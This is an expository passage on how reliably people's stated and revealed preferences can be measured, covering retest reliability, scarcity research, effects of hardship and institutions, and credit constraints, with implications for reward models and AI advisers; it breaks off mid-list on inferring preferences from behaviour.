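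Bagaïni and colleagues found the same disagreement on a larger scale. The average correlation between two measures of risk preference was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Random error limits these correlations. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, two measures of an identical trait would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. The observed correlations are far below that, so the measures must also differ in what they measure. For instance, a count of risky drives depends partly on whether a person has a car.

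Financial companies often use questionnaires to match clients with investments. An automated adviser that inferred the same clients' willingness to take risks from a lottery task would recommend different investments to many of them, and repeating the lottery task would not reveal the discrepancy.

A low retest correlation can also arise because people are alike. If errors have a variance of 1 in two groups, but true values have a variance of 3 in the first group and one third in the second, reliability is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second, although each person's answers vary by the same amount. In two of the experiments in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), people divided money between themselves and their best friend at changing exchange rates, and the researchers scored how well each person's choices fitted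 any single ranking of the options. The retest reliability of the scores was between 0.28 and 0.64, mainly because most people were about equally consistent.

Psychologists call a related problem the reliability paradox. Karvelis and Diaconescu write in *Clarifying the reliability paradox* that tasks that dependably produce an effect in a group tend to have low retest reliability. If nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, there is little difference between people to measure. A developer may therefore be able to predict how a change of wording will affect a group's answers, but not which users it will affect most.

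### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

Psychologists distinguish *rank-order* stability, in which people keep their positions relative to one another, from *mean-level* stability, in which the group's average stays the same. Suppose three people would give up 100 euros today for at least 110, 120 and 130 euros respectively in a month's time. If they ask for 130, 140 and 150 a year later, the retest correlation is 1 because the differences between them haven't changed, but all three have become less patient. If they instead ask for 130, 120 and 110, the average is the same as before, but the most and least patient have changed places.

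*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) covers discounting, which is how steeply people mark down rewards that are delayed or uncertain. Across 262 measures from 30 publications, the average level moved by about a twentieth of a standard deviation between tests, too little to distinguish from no change. The retest correlation, which shows how consistently people kept their positions relative to one another, was 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random would keep their order about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Reliability was higher for adults, for money and for retests within a month. Some of the change may come from people's circumstances rather than their preferences. For example, someone who loses access to credit has a new reason to want money now.

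*Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) argues from Dutch surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic that averages can also hide short-term changes in preferences. The surveys collected responses every day in March 2020 and from 7 to 29 December. Respondents made 20 decisions about how to divide 10,000 euros between an earlier and a later payment. The results for the two months were almost identical, with a median risk aversion of 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December. But people who answered on days when hospital admissions had risen faster were more cautious and more patient. An increase of 73 percentage points in the daily growth of admissions went with a fall in the median annual discount rate from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent.

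However, the daily figures compare different people, because each person answered no more than once a month. The 2,266 sets of answers came from 2,020 people in March and 246 of them again in December. Estimates of change within the same person were too imprecise to rule out no change. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no link with hospital admissions. Goossens and Knoef may be right that fear and uncertainty change people's preferences from day to day, but to show this they would need to question the same people on many days.

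An AI system that serves one person needs evidence of whether that person would make the same choice again, which the kidney studies measured. A stable rank among users or a stable average is not quite enough. A user who is still more patient than 80 per cent of other users may want a different savings plan if everyone has become less patient, and an average can stay the same while individual users change.

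### People who rate AI systems

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. First, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The AI system had written one reply with access to stored information about them and the other without it. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent for replies they had first called "much better" and 59 per cent for those they had called "slightly better". With so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in the kidney studies.

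If each answer is independent and ties are ignored, a match rate of 68 per cent implies that people make their usual choice 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68. That is lower than for the hard kidney comparisons. A reward model that always predicts a person's usual choice can therefore match their answers more often than the person repeats them. For the "much better" pairs, the same calculation gives a maximum accuracy of about 85 per cent. The reward model in the study reached 72.8 per cent on preferences of that strength, so inconsistent answers were probably not its only limitation.

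The researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out of this part of their work because consistency was low. Excluding them gives a cleaner signal but omits the close calls, which become more common as AI systems improve.

Pooling many people's answers gives much steadier results. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences between chatbot replies that placed advertisements differently. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each, the reliability was about 0.97. A developer who wants to know what raters prefer on average can therefore get a repeatable answer even if individuals waver. But both halves came from the same round of questions, so the test does not show whether the average would be the same a year later. It also cannot detect a bias the raters shared, because that bias would appear in both halves.

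Some raters may change their answers because they have no preference on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, which found that many people's answers to political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, which people give to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions across sessions to detect them. They add that a rater can answer consistently and still mislead the developer, for example by always reading "helpful" as "informative".

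*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some items twice and linking their pay to how often their two labels agree. In theory, this can under some conditions reveal an annotator's quality more precisely than comparing their labels with an expert's, because it avoids differences between people. But it could also encourage annotators to adopt a rule that is easy to repeat, such as always choosing the longer reply.

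### Which preferences pass

Nitsch and colleagues apply a common standard under which a reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. People's reports of how much they smoke easily meet the standard for good reliability, as does a score that combines many questions about risk. People's descriptions of their own appetite for risk and their choices between money now and money later are moderately reliable. An adviser could use them to sort clients into broad groups, but not to tell two similar clients apart. A single lottery or balloon task is too unreliable for either purpose.

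For moral judgements and ratings of AI replies, how consistently people answer seems to depend more on the difficulty of the comparison than on the subject. A developer can rely on a single answer for the easy kidney cases, but not for the hard ones or for a slight preference between two chatbot replies. If someone makes their usual choice 80 per cent of the time, asking on five separate days and taking the majority answer would identify that choice 94 per cent of the time. But a developer who can pay for 100,000 answers could then cover only 20,000 comparisons, and some people's usual choice might have changed by the fifth day.

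## Whether hardship and institutions change what people want

People who have been poor, survived a disaster or grown up under a communist government often answer questions about money, risk and the state differently from other people. To learn whether the experience caused the difference, researchers need cases in which people were exposed to it at random, or nearly so. Even then, they have to work out whether the experience changed what people want or something else that affects their answers.

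Suppose a farmer turns down a loan after a drought. Her preferences may have changed, so that she dislikes risk more than she used to. Or she may think another drought is likely, or be too worried about this week's food to read the terms properly. She may also have sold the ox she would have offered as security, so she can only get a loan on worse terms. A reliable rainfall forecast would help if her beliefs have changed, and a clearer contract would help if she is distracted. Neither would help if she has come to dislike risk more or has lost the ox.

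### The theory of scarcity

The best-known theory of short-term hardship is about attention. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Anuj Shah argue that having too little of any resource, including time, creates a distinct mindset in anyone. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) sets out the theory's two main claims and tests one of them. The first claim, the *bandwidth tax*, is that worrying about a shortage leaves less mental capacity for other tasks. The second, *tunnelling*, is that people concentrate on the scarce resource, which helps them use it well, but overlook other things, such as the interest rate on a loan.

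Neither claim requires a change in what people want. If the theory is right, a poor borrower who takes an expensive loan may have the same preferences as a rich one but pay less attention to the cost. The difference should disappear when the shortage ends.

*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) tested the bandwidth tax at a New Jersey shopping mall. The researchers asked 101 shoppers how they would deal with financial problems such as a car repair. While thinking about each problem, the shoppers completed visual patterns and did a task that required resisting their first impulse. When the repair cost 150 dollars, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well on these tasks. When it cost 1,500 dollars, the poorer half did much worse, while the richer half did as well as before. Across the experiments, the effect was around 0.9 standard deviations,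 which is very large for psychology. It did not appear when the problems used the same numbers but did not involve money, and it persisted when people were paid for correct answers.

The researchers then tested 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78 per cent had pawned belongings in the previous fifteen days, compared with 4 per cent afterwards. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten pattern puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. Those who had finished harvesting by the first test but had not yet been paid improved almost as much, so a rest from field work does not seem to explain the gain. These experiments measured how well people think under financial pressure but did not measure what they want.

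### Three shots or fifteen

Most of the direct evidence for tunnelling comes from games that Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir described in 2012. In one, "Angry Blueberries", players fired blueberries at seven targets on each level. Some players had three shots per level and others had fifteen. Players could move to the next level after one shot and keep the rest for later. Some could also borrow shots once they had used up their allowance for a level, but each borrowed shot reduced their total by two.

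Players with few shots aimed for longer and scored more points per shot. They also borrowed a much larger share of their budget and ended up worse off than similar players who could not borrow. Shah and his colleagues concluded that scarcity had made these players concentrate on the current level and neglect the drawbacks of borrowing.

When tho Pesch and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found a simpler explanation in the rules of the game.

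| | Three shots per level | Fifteen shots per level |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot, whole game | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| Points from first shot on a level | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Points from third shot on a level | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| Share of budget borrowed | 24% | 2% |
| Levels on which players could choose to borrow | 45% | 2% |
| How often they borrowed when they could | 69% | 100% |

The scores in the table come from players who could not borrow. Targets disappear when a player hits them, so later shots earn less. The first shot on a level earned 2.81 points on average and the fifteenth earned 0.69. Players with three shots never took the low-scoring late ones, which raised their average. On the shots both groups could take, the differences were small and neither group consistently scored higher. The original experiment was too small to show that the groups were equally accurate, but a much larger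 repeat by Shah and his colleagues in 2019 found no meaningful difference.

Similarly, players with three shots borrowed more because they ran out more often. They borrowed on about 31 per cent of levels (0.45 × 0.69), compared with 2 per cent for the others, even though they turned the loan down more often when they had the choice.

This comparison has a weakness, because only 40 per cent of the players with fifteen shots ever ran out, and those who did may have been unusually keen to clear every target. To address this, tho Pesch and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone received the same number of offers. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure against a drought that might later destroy some of their points. Eight of the policies were worth the shots they required and two were not. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, players with few shots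 should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.74 of the eight on average and the other players bought 4.92, a difference too small to matter. The players with few shots were also less likely to buy the two bad policies.

The game therefore shows the effect of a smaller choice set. It gives no good evidence that the players' preferences changed, and little evidence that their attention did. Players with few shots took longer to aim, but this did not make them more accurate, so it could have been hesitation.

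A defender of tunnelling could reply that insurance falls inside the tunnel because it concerns the scarce resource, while the cost of a loan falls outside it. The theory then needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as inside. Without one, its supporters can attribute every good decision by a poor person to focus and every bad one to neglect. Defenders of stable preferences have the same problem when they add a new state variable after seeing the data.

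People's budgets can affect what they look at. In an eye-tracking study by Tomm and Zhao, people with little to spend on a meal looked more at the menu prices and less at a notice about a discount, though they were no less likely to ask for the discount. This difference in attention may simply reflect different tasks, since people on a tight budget have to add up prices and people with plenty of money do not.

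### Repeating the experiments

Psychologists have applied the idea of a scarcity mindset to many other outcomes, including pain and materialism. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 such studies online, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. They chose papers at random from those that cited the 2012 experiments and met their criteria. Only four replications gave statistically significant results. The effect was smaller than in the original in 80 per cent of them, and went in the opposite direction in 30 per cent.

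O'Donnell and colleagues (2022) issued a correction to the audit. They withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original study's, fixed mistakes in two others, which barely changed the estimates, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had never been significant. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao had pointed out some of these mistakes, and they replied to the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The audit also covers only studies that researchers can run online, mostly with imagined or very mild shortages, so it provides little evidence about people who can't pay the rent.

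Three of the four successful replications asked people to think about being short of money and then to make a financial or consumer decision. In one, people who felt short of money preferred material goods to experiences. This could be a change in preference, but the title of the original study, *Seeking Lasting Enjoyment with Limited Money*, suggests that people may still want enjoyment and look for the purchase that provides it for longest. Stigler and Becker would say that these people's tastes had not changed.

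Researchers can also test the bandwidth tax by studying what happens when people receive money. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 papers with 30,341 participants, including only experiments and similar designs that changed how much real money people had. On average, more money improved cognitive performance by 0.06 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received money would do better than about 52 per cent of those who did not. For the effects found in the shopping mall, the figure would be about 82 per cent.

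Even the small effect is uncertain. The combined data were only 1.35 times as likely if money affects performance as if it does not, which is very weak evidence for an effect. Studies of cash gifts gave moderate evidence for an effect, while comparisons before and after payday gave moderate evidence against one. Comparisons before and after a harvest are hard to interpret because people may also sleep better once the work is over, or do better on a test they have taken before.

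By contrast, a larger meta-analysis, *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024), links scarcity to test scores 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations lower, but most of the evidence is correlational. Education accounts for about 60 per cent of the difference. Poor people may do worse on these tests because they had less schooling, and people who do badly on tests may also earn less. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to treat a difference between rich and poor people as an effect of money.

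Scarcity can even make choices more consistent. Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022), in *Poor and Rational*, gave Zambian farmers randomly chosen household items and offered to exchange them for others of similar value. People often keep whatever they are given, as List found among inexperienced traders of sports memorabilia. Across 5,842 decisions, the farmers showed less of this tendency when they were shorter of money, and changes in mental performance did not explain why. Preferences elicited in the lean season, when money is short, might therefore depend less on how the interviewer set up the exchange.

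### Two poor regions of China

If thinking about debt affects preferences, the effect should appear in people who face a real risk of debt. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two rural regions to imagine financial emergencies. Half imagined an emergency costing 20,000 yuan, and the other half imagined the same emergency costing 1,000 yuan. Average annual household income was about 28,500 yuan in the Yunnan sample and 11,100 in the Shaanxi sample, so the larger sum would be a severe burden in both places. In both regions, people who imagined the larger sum reported much more worry.

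In Yunnan, people who had considered the expensive emergency solved 54.6 per cent of the pattern puzzles, and the others solved 61.5 per cent. In Shaanxi, where people were poorest, the figures were 60.2 and 58.4 per cent, so there was no sign of harm. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people in Shaanxi may be so used to hardship that imagining one more problem makes no difference. Alternatively, long deprivation may already have lowered their scores as far as it could, or some may not have understood the tasks. The first two explanations concern a lifetime of poverty, which the experiment did not vary.

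The experiment also measured preferences directly. Imagining an emergency did not significantly change how people chose between money now and money later in either region, or between lotteries. The exception was a choice among hypothetical vaccines. In Yunnan, 82.1 per cent of people who had considered the expensive emergency picked the safest vaccine, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others. This could reflect a greater dislike of health risks, or sensible budgeting, since someone who has just imagined running out of money has more reason to fear a medical bill.

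The vaccine result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers tested many outcomes and did not register their analysis in advance. To allow for the number of outcomes, they assumed a significance threshold of about 0.0045 when planning the size of the study, and the vaccine result (p = 0.008) would miss it. They also analysed the regions separately, and finding a significant effect in one but not the other is weaker evidence that the regions differ than a direct comparison would be.

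In *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, Huang and Zhu (2026) report a survey of 468 other Yunnan residents that found the opposite pattern for risk. People who felt poorer rated themselves as worse at planning, and people with lower planning ratings were less cautious with lotteries. The survey can't establish causation, but it adds to mixed findings on whether scarcity makes people more cautious, less cautious or neither.

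Results for patience agree better, in that people short of money often choose the smaller, earlier payment. They may simply need cash, which is how Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, explain the impatience they found before payday. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* makes the same point about drought, after which people may need money for food whatever their preferences. The study used a laboratory experiment to separate this need from the psychological effect of losing income, and found that a loss made people more impatient. If the result holds outside the laboratory, two people with the same savings could differ in patience because one of them used to have more.

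### Growing up with falling markets

A bad decade on the stock market can affect someone for most of a working life. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether people who had lived through poor stock returns later took fewer financial risks. They averaged the returns over each person's lifetime, giving more weight to recent years.

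The same event can affect younger people more than older people. In a simple version of the weighting, the weights decline in a straight line from last year back to zero at birth, so last year's return makes up 6.7 per cent of a 30-year-old's experience and 3.3 per cent of a 60-year-old's. A return 30 percentage points below what both were used to would lower the younger person's weighted average by two points and the older person's by one.

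People who had lived through worse stock market returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did put less of their money into them. Moving from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of experienced returns raised the chance of owning shares by about 10 percentage points. Age alone cannot explain this, because the difference between young and old reversed over time. In the early 1980s, young people who had known mainly the poor returns of the 1970s held fewer shares than older people who remembered the post-war boom, but after the boom of the 1990s young people held more than older people.

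Part of the effect is a change in beliefs, since people with worse experiences also expected lower future returns. People who had lived through poor bond returns avoided bonds in particular, which looks more like distrust of an investment than a general dislike of risk. The survey question about willingness to take risks does not settle whether their attitude to risk also changed, because a person who expects shares to fall has good reason to answer no.

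A study of Finland gives stronger evidence that experience is the cause. Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki (2017), in *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice*, followed workers after the severe depression of the early 1990s, which hit some occupations and regions much harder than others. Workers in the worst-hit groups were less likely to hold risky investments years later. This was true even of those whose own income, employment and wealth had not suffered, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. People also avoided risky investments if their neighbours or relatives had suffered. They may have learned that bad times are more common than they had thought, or come to share their neighbours' and relatives' fear.

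Lifetime experience of this kind fits quite well with the view that preferences are stable once a model includes the right state variables. Anyone who knows a person's age and country can estimate the average return they have lived through by applying a fixed rule to public records. A trait that seems personal therefore depends partly on the past in a way that a model can learn. The model would still not show whether the past had affected the person's beliefs or their liking for risk.

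### Disasters and wars

Sudden disasters should be a clean test of whether hardship changes attitudes to risk, because they strike people regardless of those attitudes. Cameron and Shah (2015), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, asked people in rural Indonesia to choose between gambles for real money. Those whose villages had recently suffered a flood or earthquake chose safer gambles than people in other villages, and also thought another disaster was more likely. At least part of their caution may therefore have come from beliefs rather than preferences.

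Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, found the opposite in Japan after the 2011 earthquake. They surveyed the same people before and after it, so they could measure changes within each person instead of comparing different villages. Men in places where the shaking was stronger became more willing to take risks, and the change was still about as large five years later. These men also gambled more.

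Research on war is no more consistent. In Burundi, Voors and colleagues (2012) found that people who had experienced more violence took more risks in experiments. In Afghanistan, Callen and colleagues (2014) found that people exposed to violence were more drawn to guaranteed outcomes when they recalled a frightening event. The direction of the effect may depend on the kind of loss, the help received afterwards, or the test used, since different measures of risk-taking barely agree. Knowing only that a user has survived a disaster therefore gives a designer no good reason to raise or lower the estimate of that user's appetite for risk.

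### Living under different institutions

Bowles argued that institutions shape preferences that people then carry into new situations. The division of Germany is one of the best-known tests of this claim. For four decades after the Second World War, East Germans lived under a communist government that provided for the sick, the old and the unemployed, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In 1990 both came under the same laws.

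In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say the state. They were poorer on average, and so had more to gain from a generous state, but this did not fully explain the difference. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

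The gap narrowed from the first survey to the second. The researchers attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest to individuals changing their views. They calculated that the gap would close completely in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years, if it kept narrowing at the same rate. This estimate extends a five-year trend several decades into the future, so it is a rough guide to speed rather than a forecast.

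The change was partly in beliefs. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how well people do in life. Someone who believes this can support a larger welfare state than someone who doesn't, even if they care no more about the poor.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) later cast doubt on the comparison in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showing that the two parts of the country already differed before the war. About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. Some of the gap in attitudes may therefore predate communism or reflect who stayed. The larger gap among older people does not rule this out, because pre-war differences would also be strongest among them.

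Comparisons among East Germans partly avoid this problem. *The Long-Lasting Effects of Experiencing Communism on Attitudes towards Financial Markets* (Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi, 2020) found that decades after reunification, East Germans still invested less in shares than West Germans. The pattern was stronger among people from cities the regime had favoured as showcases, and reversed among those with bad experiences of the regime, such as heavy pollution or religious persecution. A pre-existing difference between East and West would not readily explain these differences among East Germans.

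Land titling in a settlement near Buenos Aires came closer to a random experiment. Families had occupied the land in 1981 without knowing that it had several legal owners. The government later offered to buy the land and give it to the families. Some owners accepted and others went to court, so only some families received legal titles, for reasons unconnected with the families. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, found that those with titles were more likely to say that money matters for happiness and that people can succeed on their own, and scored about 20 per cent higher on an index of such views.

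Owning land changes a family's options as well as its outlook, and a family that has just received a house may reasonably conclude that people can get ahead. Still, the two groups led similar lives in the same place, and a single legal decision brought the owners' views close to those of the general population of Buenos Aires.

### Whether people get used to poverty

Adaptive preferences are harder to study than attitudes to the state, because researchers rarely know what people wanted before they became poor. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) instead examines whether people's life satisfaction recovers after they become poor. It uses German surveys that followed almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012 and regularly asked how satisfied they were.

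If people adapt to poverty, their satisfaction should fall when they become poor and then recover while they are still poor. A person who drops from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale might be back at 6.8 five years later on the same low income. The researchers found little sign of this recovery. Satisfaction fell when people entered poverty, fell further the poorer they were, and stayed low for as long as the poverty lasted. None of the reasons for becoming poor that the researchers examined clearly led to adaptation.

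This is good evidence against the idea that poor people are generally content with their situation. It is weaker evidence about what they want, because people's satisfaction does not show how they rank their options. A family can stop hoping for a refrigerator and still be unhappy with its life. The poor people in this study also had low incomes by German standards, and they had usually been better off before and knew what they had lost. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had never had clean water, and a study of people falling into poverty cannot show how women like them would answer.

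### Which effects are large and lasting

The evidence for lasting change is strongest for experiences that went on for years. Long exposure to poor markets or to a communist state is associated with differences that are large enough to matter in practice and persist for decades, and researchers have found related effects using several methods and in more than one country. Most of these studies show changes in beliefs and attitudes, and none fully separates these from changes in preferences. Short-term scarcity can also change behaviour a great deal, but the best test of tunnelling traces the change to people's options. Any effect of money on mental performance is probably small on average, and disasters do not reliably make people more or less willing to take risks.

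Better elicitation could separate some of these explanations. If an interviewer asks only whether a saver would buy shares, the answer reflects both the saver's liking for risk and their forecast of the market. The interviewer could also ask for the forecast, and then ask what the saver would choose if returns were known to follow a stated pattern. This would show how much savers' choices still differ when their beliefs are the same. If people who grew up with falling markets still chose fewer shares, that would be much better evidence that their experience had changed what they want.

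## Whether choices can tell a preference from a constraint

An interviewer may know what a saver expects from shares but not whether the saver has money to invest. As with the family that never bought a refrigerator, a refusal looks the same whether a person does not want an option or cannot take it, and collecting more refusals does not solve this identification problem.

### Ten buyers in a hundred households

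Suppose a shop offers a fuel-saving stove to 100 households and 10 buy it. Under the pairwise formula used for reward models, buying the stove scores 2.20 lower than going without, because ln(10/90) = −2.20. Most households seem not to want the stove, and an assistant trained on this result would rarely suggest it.

Suppose that 85 of the households could not have afforded the stove. Only 15 had a real choice, and 10 of them bought it. The gap among these 15 is ln(10/5), or +0.69, so a typical household seems to want the stove, even though the purchases are the same.

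The corrected figure assumes that ability to pay is unrelated to wanting the stove, so that the 85 households that could not pay would have bought it at the same rate as the 15 that could. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Richer households may already cook with gas and have little use for a better charcoal stove, in which case the 85 want it more than the 15 do. Or some of the 15 may have the money only because they wanted the stove and saved up for it, in which case the 85 want it less. Without the assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 85 might have bought the stove if they had been able to pay, so the share of households that want it lies between 10 and 95 per cent, and the gap lies between −2.20 and +2.94.

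Even with the assumption, the analyst needs another source to know that 85 households could not pay. Sales records show only the share of households that can pay multiplied by the share that want the stove. A sales rate of 10 per cent fits equally well a town where 15 per cent can pay and two thirds want the stove, one where half can pay and a fifth want it, and one where everybody can pay and a tenth want it. Records from a million households would measure the product very precisely but would not determine the two shares.

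### A stove in Nairobi

Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, studied a real case of this kind. The Jikokoa is a charcoal stove that cost 40 dollars in Nairobi's shops. It burns the same charcoal and cooks food the same way as an ordinary stove, but is better insulated. The researchers enrolled 1,018 households in four poor settlements, where the median household earned about 5 dollars a day.

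The researchers wanted to know the most that each household would pay for a stove. Before the visit, they sealed a randomly chosen price in an envelope. The interviewer asked whether the household would buy at one price after another until its limit was clear, then opened the envelope. If the price inside was no higher than the limit, the household bought the stove at that price. Otherwise, there was no sale. Understating its limit could not lower the price a household paid, but it could lose the household a stove it wanted, so people had good reason to answer truthfully.

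Because the prices were random, chance partly decided who got a stove, so the researchers could measure the stove's effect. It cut charcoal spending by 39 per cent, saving 237 dollars over two years. Yet without a loan, households were willing to pay only 12 dollars for it on average. An analyst who took 12 dollars as the stove's value to these families would have to conclude that they hardly cared about saving money.

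Berkouwer and Dean tested two other explanations by randomly assigning households to groups. The first was that people had not noticed how much they could save. For a month, some households received text messages every three days asking what they had spent on charcoal, and then filled in a sheet with a year of expected savings. This did not change what they would pay. The second was a shortage of cash. Some households could pay over three months, at 1.16 per cent interest a month, and this raised the most they would pay, on average, by 12.54 dollars to about 25 dollars. At a price of 30 dollars, 6.9 per cent of households would buy without the loan and 34.2 per cent with it. In the pairwise formula, the gap between buying and not buying moves from −2.60 to −0.65, although the stove is the same and the loan was assigned at random.

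However, the loan did more than relax a constraint. When interviewers also showed people their future repayments, the effect of the loan fell by about 4 dollars, or a third, so part of the increase came from people overlooking what they would pay later. Some borrowers may also have named a high limit because they did not intend to repay. Borrowers repaid 72 per cent of what they owed on average, and 13 per cent of them paid less than a tenth. When the researchers replaced the limits of people who defaulted with the sums they had paid, the loan still raised the average by 4.52 dollars. Lack of credit therefore clearly held households back, but the experiment gives a less clear estimate of how much.

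It also compares different households, so it reveals an average. An adviser to one family would still not know whether that family refused because it lacked cash.

### Patience and ready money

The same confusion affects measurements of patience. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that a person's choice between money now and more money later may reflect their finances rather than the patience researchers often take it to measure.

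In one of their examples, people receive 3 units of income this week and 3 next week, and can save or borrow without interest. Their satisfaction each week is the logarithm of what they consume, so an extra unit is worth about one divided by the amount they already consume that week. A patient person, who cares equally about both weeks, consumes 3 units in each. An impatient person, who gives next week half as much weight, borrows one unit and consumes 4 this week and 2 next week.

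Suppose a researcher offers each of them a small sum, either now or next week. To the patient person, an extra unit is worth 1/3 in either week. To the impatient person, it is worth 1/4 now and 1/2 next week, but they give next week half weight, which brings the 1/2 down to 1/4. Neither would accept a smaller sum to get it sooner. The impatient person has already borrowed as much as they wanted, so their answer reflects the interest rate, not their patience.

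The opposite mistake is possible when people cannot borrow. If the patient person has 2 units this week and expects 4 next week, an extra unit is worth 1/2 this week and 1/4 next week. They will therefore give up a unit this week only for two next week, which makes them look impatient.

Dean and Sautmann tested their theory on 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. In three consecutive weeks, the head of each household chose between 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) a week later and various amounts from 50 to 400 francs now. On average, people wanted about 4.7 francs next week for each franc they gave up today. Interviewers also recorded each household's income, spending and any mishap, such as an illness, a theft or damage to the house.

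The researchers then compared each household with itself in other weeks. An extra 100 dollars from sources the household could hardly control, such as rent from tenants, lowered the 4.7 by about 0.4. A mishap raised it by nearly 0.3. People were also more patient in weeks when their savings grew. These results are hard to explain if the choices measure a fixed trait.

Dean and Sautmann found that people's patience was linked most clearly to income they do not control and had almost no link to wages. If patience had changed first and affected people's finances afterwards, the link should have been strongest for income they do control, such as wages, because an impatient person can work more hours.

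Each week, at least 7 per cent of people chose to lose money by waiting, preferring 300 francs in a week to 350 now. They might have had a very unusual preference for receiving money later, or they might have had nowhere safe to keep cash. The researchers had included these choices with the second possibility in mind.

The correlation between a person's choices in different weeks was about 0.7, similar to the retest correlations in other studies of patience. Some of the apparent error or change in taste in such studies may therefore be a change in how much cash people had. But income in Bamako did not vary at random. Also, 238 people took the earlier payment every time, and they may have been desperate for cash, doubted that the interviewer would return, or paid no attention to the question.

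### The same people, paid in money and in time

Carvalho and colleagues controlled timing better by randomly assigning 3,821 Americans with household incomes of up to $40,000 to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. Median spending over the week before the survey was a fifth to a third lower in the group surveyed before payday.

About a thousand of them divided 500 dollars between an earlier cheque and a later one that earned interest. The earlier cheque went out that day in some versions and four weeks later in others. Sending it that day instead of four weeks later raised the amount people put into it by 10.60 dollars more before payday than after. On its own, this could mean that being short of money weakens self-control.

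The researchers therefore also offered a choice about work. People could complete a short survey within 5 days or a 30-minute survey within 35 days. People tended to put off work when the early deadline was close, but those surveyed before payday did so no more than those surveyed after it. Being short of cash makes a dollar more useful today without making free time more useful. Weaker self-control should have changed both kinds of choice, whereas a lack of cash explains why only the choices about money changed.

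This is a clever way to separate preference from constraint, because it repeats the same trade-off in a form that the constraint does not affect. It is not conclusive, since people may be patient about money and impatient about chores for other reasons. About 30 per cent of the early group also started this survey after payday, which makes any difference between the groups harder to detect. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports a laboratory result that suggests cash may not be the only influence.

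### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

A machine cannot avoid these experiments by choosing the simplest of all possible explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails even if the machine can predict exactly what the person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine has only the resulting behaviour, p(R), to learn from. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

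Take a family that refuses the stove when it has to pay at once but buys it with a loan. Here are four explanations that predict this perfectly:

- The family wants to save on charcoal, is short of cash and manages its money fairly well.
- The family wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions whatever the reward function contains.
- The family is perfectly rational and gets one point for each thing it does, including refusing stoves without loans and buying stoves with them.
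- The family loses one point for each thing it does and always chooses the worst action available.

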